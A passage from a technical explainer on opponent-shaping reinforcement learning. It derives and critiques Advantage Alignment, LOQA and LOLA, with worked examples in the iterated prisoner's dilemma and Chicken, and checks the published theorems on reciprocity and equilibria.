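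D-BOS had mixed results against PPO. In Avalon, the agents won 34% of games with plain PPO and 42% with D-BOS looking three moves ahead. The best version, which estimated each observer's view separately and looked one move ahead, won 56%. In Rescue-the-General, a game with visual input, the win rate was 10% with PPO, about 20% with D-BOS at three moves and 7% at five moves. The standard error of the three-move result was 14 percentage points, so the gain over PPO could be due to chance. In a Coin Game with hidden roles, D-BOS had no clear advantage over PPO.

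Sane and colleagues tested their agents only against opponents that had trained alongside them, so they do not know whether the policies would work against others. They did not compare their method with LOLA or Advantage Alignment because they thought both required too much computation for games with complex visual input. That reason applies to Rescue-the-General, but the agents in Avalon and the Coin Game used simpler networks without image processing. It is therefore still unknown whether shaping beliefs works better than shaping an opponent's learning in a game where both are possible.

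## How Advantage Alignment is derived and computed

LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness), the method that Advantage Alignment builds on, replaces LOLA's prediction of the opponent's next update with an assumption about how the opponent picks its actions. Aghajohari and colleagues assume in *LOQA* that the opponent chooses in proportion to the exponential of its Q-values:

$$\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}.$$

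Q²(s,b) is the return that agent 2 expects after its own action *b*, averaged over the actions agent 1 might take. The formula is a softmax, a standard way to turn values into probabilities. Agent 2 cooperates half the time when its Q-values for cooperating and defecting are equal, and 62% of the time if agent 1 then raises the Q-value of cooperating by 0.5.

Q² depends on how agent 1 will respond in later rounds, so the opponent's action probabilities are a function of θ₁. Agent 1 can therefore differentiate them with respect to θ₁ without simulating any change in θ₂.

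LOQA estimates the derivative from ordinary play. The opponent's discounted rewards from time *t* onward are a sample of Q²(s_t,b_t), and REINFORCE gives the effect of agent 1's later actions on their average. An episode provides such a sample only for the action the opponent actually took. For the other actions, LOQA uses the estimates of a neural network and treats them as constants. The derivative of the log-probability is then

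$$\nabla_1\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)=\left(1-\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\right)\nabla_1\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t).$$

The factor in front approaches zero when the opponent already takes the action almost every time, because agent 1 can barely make that action more likely.

A LOQA update takes about as much computation as an ordinary policy gradient update. Aghajohari and colleagues report that their agents trained in the Coin Game in two hours on one GPU, while POLA needed eight hours. But the REINFORCE estimate was too noisy, so they used Loaded DiCE to reduce its variance. LOQA also requires a finite set of actions, because with continuous actions the sum in the softmax becomes an integral that the agent cannot compute. Advantage Alignment needs neither Loaded DiCE nor this sum.

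### The two assumptions

Duque and colleagues start from two assumptions about the agents:

1. Each agent learns to maximise its own value.
2. Each opponent takes an action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is its Q-value for that action.

The constant β sets how strongly the opponent prefers actions with higher Q-values. At β = 0 the opponent acts at random, and at very high β it almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

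Under Assumption 1, the opponent keeps its Q-values up to date, and Assumption 2 describes how it acts on them. When agent 1 changes its policy, the returns from the opponent's actions change, so an opponent that maximises its return has to learn the new values and change its behaviour.

Always Defect violates both assumptions because it never learns and ignores its Q-values. Advantage Alignment cannot shape such an opponent, although a policy trained with it against adaptive opponents may still defend itself well. The assumptions also ignore how long an opponent takes to learn. LOLA models the opponent as a naive learner that takes one small step, whereas Advantage Alignment assumes an opponent that acts as if it had already learned the values of agent 1's new policy.

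### The derivation

In the ordinary policy gradient, only agent 1's own action probabilities depend on θ₁. Under Assumption 2 the opponent's do too, so the gradient gains a term:

$$\nabla_1V^1=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tA^1_t\left(\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_1\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

Here A¹_t is short for the joint-action advantage A¹(s_t,a_t,b_t). The new term changes agent 1's policy to make the opponent more likely to take actions that benefit agent 1. The equation assumes that the episodes come from an opponent with softmax probabilities, but in training they come from the opponent's actual policy, so the result is only as accurate as Assumption 2.

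**The normaliser.** The logarithm of the softmax has two parts:

$$\log\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)=\beta Q^2(s,b)-\log\sum_{b'}\exp\left(\beta Q^2(s,b')\right).$$

The second part is the same for every action *b*. Its derivative is thus a constant in any given state, and the constant multiplies agent 1's advantage. By definition, that advantage averages to zero over both agents' actions, so the second part drops out. What remains is

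$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tA^1_t\,\nabla_1Q^2(s_t,b_t)\right].$$

**The opponent's Q-value.** With the average over agent 1's current action written out, this is

$$Q^2(s_t,b_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^1}\left[r^2(s_t,a,b_t)+\gamma V^2(s_{t+1})\right].$$

Duque and colleagues drop the derivative of the immediate reward. For the value of the next state they use REINFORCE, which works for the opponent's return just as it does for agent 1's:

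$$\nabla_1V^2(s_{t+1})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t-1}A^2_k\,\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a_k\mid s_k)\right].$$

The derivative is with respect to agent 1's parameters, so it contains agent 1's log-probabilities, but the advantage is the opponent's.

**The reordering.** Substituting this into the previous expression gives a sum over pairs of times. The discounts γ^t, γ and γ^(k−t−1) multiply to γ^k:

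$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\sum_{k>t}\gamma^kA^1_tA^2_k\,\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a_k\mid s_k)\right].$$

In each pair, agent 1 did better or worse than expected at the earlier time, and the opponent did so at the later time. Collecting all pairs with the same later time, and now using *t* for the later time and *k* for the earlier one, gives

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\left(\sum_{k<t}A^1_k\right)A^2_t\,\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

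Duque and colleagues gave this form, without β, in the first version of their paper in June 2024. The published version has different discounts in its main result, equation 8:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t\,\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

These discounts do not follow from the derivation's two assumptions. In the published appendix, Duque and colleagues shift the start of a sum without adjusting its exponent, and the exponent changes again in the last line. The discounts give agent 1's recent advantages more weight than its older ones, which is sensible for an agent that should react to how others have treated it lately. Duque and colleagues seem to have treated the discount as adjustable, since for the Coin Game they list a discount of 0.96 for rewards and a separate one of 0.9 for Advantage Alignment.

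### Two approximations

The derivation drops the derivative of the opponent's immediate reward, although that reward depends on agent 1's current action and therefore on θ₁. The next line also omits the current action's effect on the next state.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), dropping the reward makes no difference on average. Agent 1's defection lowers the opponent's reward by 2 whatever the opponent does, so the missing derivative is the same for every *b* and averages out, as the normaliser does. But in some games, such as one where two agents claim shares of the same item, the amount by which agent 1's action lowers the opponent's reward depends on how much the opponent has claimed.

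The other approximation concerns the product of A¹_t and the gradient of Q². Let *G*_t be the sum over later times that estimates this gradient. For a given state and opponent action, the derivation requires the average of A¹_t multiplied by the average of *G*_t, with a separate draw of agent 1's action for each. Duque and colleagues take both factors from a single episode, in which the same action *a*_t determines A¹_t and influences everything that follows. They therefore estimate

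$$\mathbb{E}[A^1_tG_t\mid s_t,b_t]=\mathbb{E}[A^1_t\mid s_t,b_t]\;\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t,b_t]+\operatorname{Cov}(A^1_t,G_t\mid s_t,b_t),$$

and the covariance does not belong in the gradient. They justify the step by saying that the two factors are independent given the past, but this would require the past to include *a*_t. In the main text they appeal to the earlier experiments with LOQA, where estimates from a single episode worked well.

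Both approximations arose when the assumption about the opponent changed. In the first version, the opponent's Q-values were conditioned on agent 1's current action. With that action fixed, the immediate reward does not depend on θ₁ and the two factors are independent, so both steps are exact. But the opponent would have to know agent 1's simultaneous move, and the normaliser would depend on *a* and no longer average out. The published assumption is more realistic and makes the normaliser step exact.

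### The modified advantage

Equation 8 and the ordinary policy gradient both multiply ∇₁ log π¹(a_t|s_t), so Duque and colleagues combine them into an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t.$$

The sum in brackets is positive if agent 1 has recently done better than expected, and negative if it has done worse. It sets how much weight agent 1 gives to the opponent's current advantage, and with which sign. There are four cases, which Duque and colleagues named in the first version:

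| Agent 1's past advantages | Opponent's current advantage | Effect on the action's probability | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Rises | Cooperative |
| Positive | Negative | Falls | Empathetic |
| Negative | Positive | Falls | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | Rises | Spiteful |

The extra term makes agent 1 more likely to help the opponent and less likely to hurt it after a good past, but favours actions that hurt the opponent after a bad past. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that, after a bad past, the term points away from the update that would improve the opponent's objective.

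Agent 1's advantages in the sum come from earlier steps, so the spiteful case is retaliation for past treatment. Any harm the present action does to agent 1 enters separately through A¹_t. The first version of the paper instead explains the four cases as if both advantages came from the same action. It describes the spiteful case as making an action more likely although it hurts both agents, which it calls counterintuitive and compares to mutually assured destruction. In an experiment that removed cases from the update, Coin Game agents became less cooperative without the cooperative and empathetic cases, and more cooperative without the vengeful and spiteful ones.

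A three-step episode with made-up advantages shows the arithmetic. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1:

| Step | A¹ | A² | Discounted past sum | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36 | 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.070 |

At step 1, agent 1 did worse than expected, so an ordinary policy gradient would make its action less likely. But the opponent did better than expected, and so had agent 1 at the previous step, so the modified advantage A* is positive and the action becomes more likely. If agent 1's first advantage is −1 instead of 1, the past sum at step 1 is −0.9 and A* falls to −1.148. At step 2, where the opponent did worse than expected, the same change raises A* from 0.070 to 0.654.

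### From advantages to reciprocity

The past sum leads to reciprocity only if it reflects how the opponent has behaved. It does when two IPD players choose every move by coin toss, because agent 1's joint-action advantage is then positive (+0.5 or +1.5) if the opponent cooperates and negative (−0.5 or −1.5) if it defects.

From this starting point, one can calculate how an update changes the log-odds that agent 1 cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives the average gradient for γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The last column shows what it would be if agent 1 drew a separate action for each factor, as the derivation requires:

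| Previous round (agent 1, opponent) | Naive gradient | Advantage Alignment | With separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Defect, cooperate | −0.25 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Cooperate, defect | −0.25 | −0.86 | −0.66 |
| Defect, defect | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.66 |

The naive gradient pushes the agent towards defection after every outcome. Advantage Alignment pushes the agent towards defection much more strongly after the opponent has defected than after the opponent has cooperated, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate.

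The single-episode approximation changes the result noticeably. With separate actions, the gradient depends only on the opponent's last move, as in tit-for-tat. With a shared action, it also depends on agent 1's own last move, because agent 1's gain from defecting is included in its past advantages. As a result, agent 1 becomes more cooperative after exploiting the opponent than after mutual cooperation. The difference between the columns applies only to this starting point and does not measure the error later in training.

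If the opponent always defects and agent 1 has learned to expect it, each defection contributes nothing to the past sum. Cooperation that both agents expect also contributes nothing. Advantage Alignment can therefore teach reciprocity only while the agents' behaviour still varies. Aghajohari and colleagues saw a related problem with LOQA in the IPD. Once training episodes consisted almost entirely of cooperation, the agents became less likely to retaliate when an opponent defected.

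### The training loop

Advantage Alignment alternates between playing and learning. In each iteration, Duque and colleagues take these steps:

1. Both agents play an episode with their current policies.
2. Two neural networks, the critics, learn to predict the agents' returns. One trains on agent 1's rewards and the other on agent 2's. Each critic reduces the gap between its prediction and the reward just received plus its own discounted prediction for the next step.
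3. The algorithm uses the critics to estimate both agents' advantages at every step, with generalized advantage estimation, a standard method that combines estimates over shorter and longer horizons.
4. Each agent updates its policy with the ordinary gradient plus the Advantage Alignment term.

The extra term adds little computation. The algorithm can keep the past sum as a single running number, updating it at each step by adding agent 1's latest advantage and multiplying by γ. It treats the advantages as fixed weights, so the update needs only first derivatives of agent 1's own log-probabilities. But the term multiplies estimates from two critics, so errors in either one carry over into the gradient.

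Proximal Advantage Alignment replaces the ordinary advantage in PPO's objective with the modified one, so the clipping depends on the sign of A*. In the three-step example, at the first step after the start, A¹ is negative but A* is positive, so PPO limits how far the action's probability can rise instead of how far it can fall. Duque and colleagues tried both the plain and proximal versions in three games. The plain version performed better in the Coin Game and a negotiation game, and the proximal version performed better in Commons Harvest, where seven agents share bushes of regrowing apples.

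The implementation also departs from equation 8. Duque and colleagues write that they use

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\frac{1}{1+t}\left(\sum_{k<t}A^1_k\right)A^2_t\,\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

which turns the past sum into roughly an average of all earlier advantages. They report that it works better in practice and explain that it takes more future terms into account than the factor γ^t does. But with γ = 0.9, 1/(1+t) is smaller than γ^t for more than 30 steps, and their IPD games last only 16 rounds. In those games the change gives less weight to later steps. Relative to equation 8, it also stops old advantages from fading faster than recent ones, which may be the more important difference.

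The choice of weighting can change the direction of an update. In the three-step example, the shaping contribution at step 1 falls from 0.648 to 0.4, so it no longer outweighs agent 1's own advantage of −0.5.

In the derivation, β describes how the opponent responds to its Q-values. In the experiments, the researchers set it as a weight: 0.3 in the IPD, 0.25 in the Coin Game and 3 in the negotiation game. In Commons Harvest, most runs with a weight of 0.5 produced greedy agents. A weight of 2 mostly produced agents that preserved the bushes and earned the most as a group, but greedy opponents could exploit them. The choice of β therefore affects what kind of cooperation the agents learn, as does the choice of look-ahead rate in LOLA.

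Self-play simplifies training, since every agent can use the same networks. Duque and colleagues also store past versions of the agent and use them as opponents, which keeps the behaviour in training more varied. In Commons Harvest, for example, five agents follow the current policy and two follow stored ones, and the update uses only the five current agents' episodes.

The published running times do not clearly show that Advantage Alignment is faster than LOQA. Duque and colleagues report 30 minutes for the Coin Game. Aghajohari and colleagues give two hours for LOQA in their main text but 15 minutes in their appendix, on the same type of processor. Neither paper compares the two methods' speed under matched conditions.

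### Continuous actions and more than two agents

Advantage Alignment never has to sum or integrate over the opponent's possible actions, because the softmax normaliser drops out. It needs only the advantages and the log-probability of agent 1's own action, or the log-density if the action is continuous.

Duque and colleagues use this in the negotiation game, where each agent claims an amount between 0 and 5 of each item. The policy network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the agent samples a number from that distribution and maps it into the allowed range. Training was unstable, apparently when the policy concentrated near the maximum claim of 5, so they selected the saved version with the best return instead of the last one.

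With *n* agents, each opponent's action probabilities depend on agent *i*'s policy, so the gradient gains one extra term per opponent. The modified advantage becomes

$$A^{*,i}_t=A^i_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\right)\sum_{j\ne i}A^j_t.$$

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the same formula and also combines it with PPO.

The past sum in this formula does not distinguish between opponents. If one agent harms agent *i*, the sum can turn negative, and agent *i* then gives a negative weight to the advantages of all the other agents, so it may learn to punish agents that did nothing wrong. The assumptions do not require this, because in an exact derivation each opponent's weight would depend only on how that opponent's own action affected agent *i*, averaged over what the others might have done. The collective punishment comes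 from using a single episode, in which all the agents' actions affect both factors.

### What the agent needs to know

During training, Advantage Alignment needs the opponent's advantage at every step. To train the second critic, agent 1 must see the opponent's rewards or have some other estimate of the opponent's values. Unlike LOLA, Advantage Alignment doesn't need the opponent's parameters or learning rate. LOQA has similar requirements. Aghajohari and colleagues gave their LOQA agents the opponent's actual Q-function and suggested that an agent could use its own estimate instead, but LOQA also uses the opponent's rewards directly.

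In self-play, the researcher controls both agents and knows both rewards, but someone else's agent may have private goals. The original rules of the negotiation game hide each agent's item values from the other. Duque and colleagues made these values public because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over ordinary PPO.

After training, the agent needs only its policy to act. It no longer uses either critic or computes advantages, so it does not need to know the opponent's rewards or values beyond what every player can observe in the game.

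An Advantage Alignment agent must recognise good and bad treatment from its observations. If they carried no information about the past, it would have to act the same way after both and could not learn to reciprocate. In the IPD, the last pair of moves is enough. In the Coin Game, the policy has a recurrent network that can remember who took which coins, and in the negotiation game it sees the previous round's claims.

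### Why not maximise the sum of rewards?

An agent that trains on the sum of both agents' rewards uses A¹_t + A²_t as its advantage. Advantage Alignment uses the same two quantities, but the weight on A²_t depends on the past and can be negative.

In the three-step example, the summed advantage at step 1 is 0.3 whether agent 1's first advantage was 1 or −1. With Advantage Alignment, the value is 0.148 if the first advantage was 1 and −1.148 if it was −1. For the two coin-tossing players in the IPD, the gradient of the summed reward is +0.25 after every outcome of the previous round, so the agent learns to cooperate even with an opponent that has just defected.

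In the negotiation game, PPO agents trained on the sum of rewards did well with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. The agents trained on summed rewards had not learned to retaliate, because an agent maximizing that sum has no reason to harm an opponent unless it gains at least as much as the opponent loses.

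## What the proofs about Advantage Alignment establish

Duque and colleagues state three theorems. Theorems 1 and 2 relate the shaping terms of LOLA and LOQA to that of Advantage Alignment, and Theorem 3 is the claim that Advantage Alignment leaves Nash equilibria unchanged. The algebra behind Theorem 2 is correct. The proof of Theorem 1 contains three errors, although a weaker result still holds, and Theorem 3 fails for some equilibria in which both players choose at random. The version they submitted for peer review has the same theorems and nearly the same proofs as the final one. The objections below come from checking the algebra, not from a published critique, so each includes the steps needed to repeat the check.

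### Theorem 2: LOQA

According to Theorem 2, LOQA's shaping term is the Advantage Alignment term with an additional factor on each of agent 1's past advantages:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}\left(1-\tilde\pi^2(b_k\mid s_k)\right)A^1_k\right)A^2_t\,\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

Here π̃² is LOQA's estimate of the opponent's policy. The factor arises because LOQA differentiates only the Q-value of the action *b* that the opponent took. That Q-value appears twice in the log-probability,

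$$\log\tilde\pi^2(b\mid s)=Q^2(s,b)-\log\Big(\exp Q^2(s,b)+\sum_{b'\ne b}\exp Q^2(s,b')\Big),$$

and the first Q²(s,b) contributes ∇₁Q²(s,b) to the derivative. The one inside the logarithm contributes the same gradient multiplied by exp Q²(s,b) over the whole sum, which is π̃²(b|s). Subtracting leaves (1 − π̃²(b|s)) ∇₁Q²(s,b). From there the proof follows the derivation of Advantage Alignment, including its two approximations and its unexplained discounts.

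Duque and colleagues call the factor a scalar, but it differs from step to step and can change the direction of the update. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p* and defects otherwise. Before any sampling approximation, the full derivative of the softmax and LOQA's shortcut give multiples of

$$\nabla_1Q^2(s,C)-\nabla_1Q^2(s,D)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-p)\,\nabla_1Q^2(s,C)-p\,\nabla_1Q^2(s,D),$$

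with the same multiplier in both cases. At *p* = 0.5 LOQA's expression is exactly half the other. At *p* = 0.9 the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so LOQA mainly makes defection less profitable for the opponent and does little to make cooperation more profitable. A change in agent 1's policy that raised both Q-values equally would give the opponent no reason to act differently. The full derivative ignores such a change, but LOQA does not unless *p* is 0.5.

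Theorem 2 therefore describes LOQA as Aghajohari and colleagues implemented it. Differentiating all the Q-values in LOQA's model of the opponent gives the Advantage Alignment term without the factor.

### Theorem 1: LOLA

In Theorem 1, Duque and colleagues give LOLA's shaping term as

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\left(\sum_{k\ge t}d_{k-t}\,\gamma^{k-t}A^1_kA^2_{k-t}\right)\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

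where β is now the opponent's step size and *d* measures how often a combination of state and actions occurs, with later occurrences discounted. Like Advantage Alignment, this multiplies the two agents' advantages, but it pairs different ones. Advantage Alignment weights the opponent's current advantage by agent 1's past advantages. In this formula, agent 1's action at step 10 depends on its own advantage at step 10 times the opponent's at step 0, then on its own at step 11 times the opponent's at step 1, and so on. Nothing in the game links those times.

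The proof starts from the wrong term. Duque and colleagues expand (∇₁∇₂V¹)∇₂V², but the rule Foerster and colleagues published contains (∇₁∇₂V²)∇₂V¹. The first expression is the adapting term, which LOLA drops and LookAhead keeps. Pairs of LookAhead agents mostly defect in the IPD, so even a flawless proof starting from it would not explain why LOLA agents cooperate. Duque and colleagues started from the correct term in the first version of their paper.

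The next error concerns a product of two sums. Let *u*_k and *v*_k be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the agents' actions at step *k*:

$$u_k=\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a_k\mid s_k),\qquad v_k=\nabla_2\log\pi^2(b_k\mid s_k).$$

The estimator of the mixed derivative multiplies the reward at step *t* by every pairing of a *u* and a *v* up to that step. For *t* = 1 this gives

$$(u_0+u_1)(v_0+v_1)^\top=u_0v_0^\top+u_0v_1^\top+u_1v_0^\top+u_1v_1^\top.$$

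The published proof sorts the pairs by the sum of their two indices and keeps only those whose sum is at most *t*. At *t* = 1, it therefore omits the last pair, whose indices sum to 2. In a game of 16 rounds, the last reward should multiply 256 pairs, but the proof keeps only 136 of them.

Some of the lost products are essential to reciprocity. Suppose agent 1 responds at step 9 to what the opponent did at step 8. The response affects the opponent's rewards from step 9 onward, but the proof includes only those from step 17 (9 + 8) onward. The first version made a different error here by counting pairs too often. It counted the pair from step 0 once for the reward at step 0, twice for the reward at step 1 and three times for the reward at step 2.

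Finally, Duque and colleagues assume that the gradients ∇₂ log π²(b|s), taken over all states and actions, form an orthonormal basis. Each gradient would then have length 1 and be perpendicular to all the others. But the probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, and differentiating that sum gives

$$\sum_b\pi^2(b\mid s)\,\nabla_2\log\pi^2(b\mid s)=0.$$

If the opponent can only cooperate or defect, the gradients for the two actions point in opposite directions in each state, because making one action more likely makes the other less likely. They therefore cannot be perpendicular, which the assumption requires. With more actions, the gradients are still linearly dependent, so no policy that gives every action a positive probability satisfies the assumption.

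### What survives of the link to LOLA

A correct calculation starts from (∇₁∇₂V²)∇₂V¹. Multiplying each *v*_k by the vector ∇₂V¹ gives a number,

$$w_k=v_k^\top\,\nabla_2V^1,$$

which is positive if the opponent's action at step *k* would become more likely when the opponent's parameters moved in agent 1's favour. Each pair now consists of a *u* and a *w*. The opponent's reward at any step multiplies all pairs up to that step, so a pair counts towards every reward from the later of its two times onward. Sorting the pairs by that later time, *t*, turns the rewards into the opponent's Q-value at *t*. Subtracting the value V²(s_t) does not change the average, because every pair contains a *u* or a *w* from step *t*, and each of these averages to zero in a given state. LOLA's shaping term is therefore η times

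$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tA^2_t\left(u_t\sum_{k<t}w_k\;+\;u_tw_t\;+\;w_t\sum_{k<t}u_k\right)\right].$$

The product of *u*_t with the sum of past *w*'s has the form of Advantage Alignment, with *w*_k in place of agent 1's past advantage. How closely *w*_k matches that advantage depends on how the opponent's policy is parameterized. In a game with two actions, suppose the opponent has a separate parameter for each state, the log-odds of cooperating there. Then

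$$w_k=d(s_k)\,\pi^2(C\mid s_k)\,\pi^2(D\mid s_k)\,A^1(s_k,b_k),$$

where *d*(s) is the discounted number of visits to state *s*, and A¹(s,b) is agent 1's advantage when the opponent takes action *b*, averaged over agent 1's own actions. In this case *w*_k has the same sign as that advantage, or is zero. In a neural network, changing the policy in one state also changes it in others, so the signs can differ.

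When both players in the IPD toss a coin for every move, the other two products average to zero. With γ = 0.9, LOLA's shaping term then changes agent 1's log-odds of cooperating by about +0.27η per visit after the opponent has cooperated and −0.27η after it has defected. The corresponding values for Advantage Alignment with separately drawn actions are +0.41 and −0.41. At this starting point, both methods therefore push agent 1 towards the same kind of reciprocity, which supports the idea behind Theorem 1.

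In other games the remaining products matter. Take a made-up game in which agent 1 first decides whether to build a bridge, at a cost of 1. If it does, agent 2 decides whether to cross, which is worth 1 to agent 2 and 2 to agent 1. Agent 1 builds with probability *x* and agent 2 crosses with probability *y*, so

$$V^1=2xy-x,\qquad V^2=xy.$$

At *x* = *y* = 0.5, agent 1's naive gradient is 2*y* − 1 = 0. The LOLA correction is η(∇₁∇₂V²)(∇₂V¹) = η · 1 · 2*x* = η, so a LOLA agent builds more often. An Advantage Alignment agent has no past advantages when it makes its only decision, so its extra term is zero.

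The difference arises because LOLA assumes a naive learner, which learns faster in states it visits often, while Advantage Alignment assumes an opponent that needs no practice. Under LOLA's assumption, building the bridge more often benefits agent 1 because it gives agent 2 more practice at crossing.

Duque and colleagues list among their contributions a proof that LOLA "and its variations" implicitly perform Advantage Alignment. The partial result also applies to SOS, which includes LOLA's shaping term with a variable weight. None of the theorems covers POLA or COLA, which calculate their updates differently.

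### Theorem 3: Nash equilibria

According to Theorem 3, the Advantage Alignment term is zero when two players are at a Nash equilibrium, so it will not move them. The proof uses a correct lemma that, in equilibrium, every action a player uses in a given state has an own-action advantage of zero. These actions must all earn the player the same expected return, since otherwise it would do better to drop the worse ones.

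Duque and colleagues then set the advantages in the algorithm to zero, but those are joint-action advantages. A player who is indifferent between its own actions can still gain or lose from what the other player does. If the algorithm used own-action advantages instead, the extra term would have no effect, in or out of equilibrium. The opponent's own-action advantage doesn't depend on agent 1's current action, so its product with ∇₁ log π¹(a_t|s_t) averages to zero under any policies.

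Chicken, the game between two drivers, provides a counterexample when played twice. The payoffs, with agent 1's first, are:

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent 1 goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the opponent swerves with probability 1/2, agent 1's expected payoff is 2 whether it swerves or goes straight. The same holds for the opponent, so it is an equilibrium for both to toss a fair coin in each round, whatever happened before. This equilibrium also fits Advantage Alignment's assumption about the opponent, because a softmax over two equal Q-values gives each action a probability of 1/2 at any β.

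Each player expects 2 per round, so agent 1's advantage in the first round is its payoff minus 2. In the second round, the opponent gets 3.5 on average if agent 1 swerves and 0.5 if it goes straight, which makes the opponent's average advantage +1.5 or −1.5. Suppose agent 1 remembers the first round and has a separate log-odds of swerving after each outcome. At a probability of 1/2, the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for swerving and −0.5 for going straight. The average of the opponent's advantage times this derivative is

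$$\tfrac12(1.5)(0.5)+\tfrac12(-1.5)(-0.5)=0.75.$$

Multiplying by agent 1's first-round advantage gives the extra term, with β and γ set to 1:

| First round (agent 1, opponent) | Agent 1's first-round advantage | Extra term for swerving in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | +1 | +0.75 |
| Swerve, straight | −1 | −0.75 |
| Straight, swerve | +2 | +1.5 |
| Straight, straight | −2 | −1.5 |

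The ordinary policy gradient is zero here, so the extra term alone determines the update. Agent 1 becomes more likely to swerve after a good first round and less likely after a bad one. The equilibrium requires a swerve probability of exactly 1/2, so the update moves the players away from it.

The single-episode approximation does not cause this. With separately drawn actions, the extra term is +1.125 after the opponent has swerved and −1.125 after it has gone straight. The result does depend on memory, because if agent 1 had to use the same probability after every first round, the extra term would average to zero over the four equally likely outcomes.

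An agent trained with a shaping method has good reason to leave such an equilibrium, because it takes into account how the other player will respond to a change in its policy. LOLA agents leave the stable points of the Tandem game for this reason. Advantage Alignment agents would not, because the Tandem game has only one round, and without earlier rounds the method reduces to the ordinary policy gradient.

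Theorem 3 does hold for two-player equilibria in which at least one player never randomises. If the opponent always takes the same action in a given state, agent 1's joint-action advantage equals its own-action advantage. This is zero by the lemma, so the past sum is zero. If agent 1 never randomises, the opponent's current advantage is zero for the same reason.

When neither player randomises, the result holds whether or not the players are at an equilibrium. Only one pair of actions can occur in each state, so the value of the state equals the return from that pair, and both advantages are zero. This makes the gradient zero as well. The same happens with two players who always cooperate in the IPD, although either could gain by defecting.

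Trained agents never reach this case exactly, because a softmax policy with finite parameters gives every action some probability. Duque and colleagues also list an entropy weight for their agents, 0.15 in the IPD and 0.1 in the Coin Game. Theorem 3 does not account for this entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied.

### No guarantee of cooperation or of safety

Mutual defection is an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, so Theorem 3 applies to it as well as to a pair of tit-for-tat players. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that training will end in cooperation. It also does not show whether agents near an equilibrium will move towards it or away, because a zero gradient at the equilibrium does not determine how agents nearby move.

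The three theorems don't establish whether agents that start near mutual defection in the IPD will learn to cooperate. Suppose both players cooperate in 1% of rounds, whatever happened before, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. After a round in which only the opponent cooperated, the Advantage Alignment gradient on agent 1's log-odds of cooperating is about +0.022, so agent 1 starts to learn to reciprocate. After mutual defection, the gradient is about −0.010, so agent 1 becomes less likely to cooperate in that situation. About 98% of rounds follow mutual defection, and only about 1% follow cooperation by the opponent alone. Reciprocity might grow enough to make cooperation worthwhile, or cooperation might become so rare that the agents have almost nothing to learn from.

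Theorems about convergence to cooperation exist for other algorithms. Duque and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, *Q-learners can provably collude in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, in which Bertrand and colleagues prove that agents that learn Q-values by playing against themselves and start with optimistic estimates arrive at Pavlov. This strategy cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. Duque and colleagues prove no such result for Advantage Alignment, nor the kind of local convergence that Letcher and colleagues proved for SOS.

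The proofs also don't establish a limit on how much an opponent can gain from an Advantage Alignment agent, or on how much the agent can lose. No such limit can hold at every point where the gradient is zero, because the gradient is zero when both players always cooperate, and any opponent can exploit a player who always cooperates. Agents that still varied their actions would move away from this point during training, so a useful theorem would have to cover only the policies that training reaches.

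Such a theorem would also need a different model of the opponent. Advantage Alignment assumes opponents respond to their Q-values, but an exploiter may choose any policy, including one that accepts losses now to change what the agent learns. The claim that Advantage Alignment agents resist exploitation therefore rests on experiments.

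## Experiments in which the agents learn together

In the most common experiment on opponent shaping, researchers train all the agents at the same time and record how the agents end up behaving. This tests whether a learning rule takes agents from ordinary starting points to cooperation or to defection, which the theorems leave open. It cannot show how an agent would perform against outsiders, because each agent has only played with partners that learned alongside it.

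### LOLA and Advantage Alignment in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

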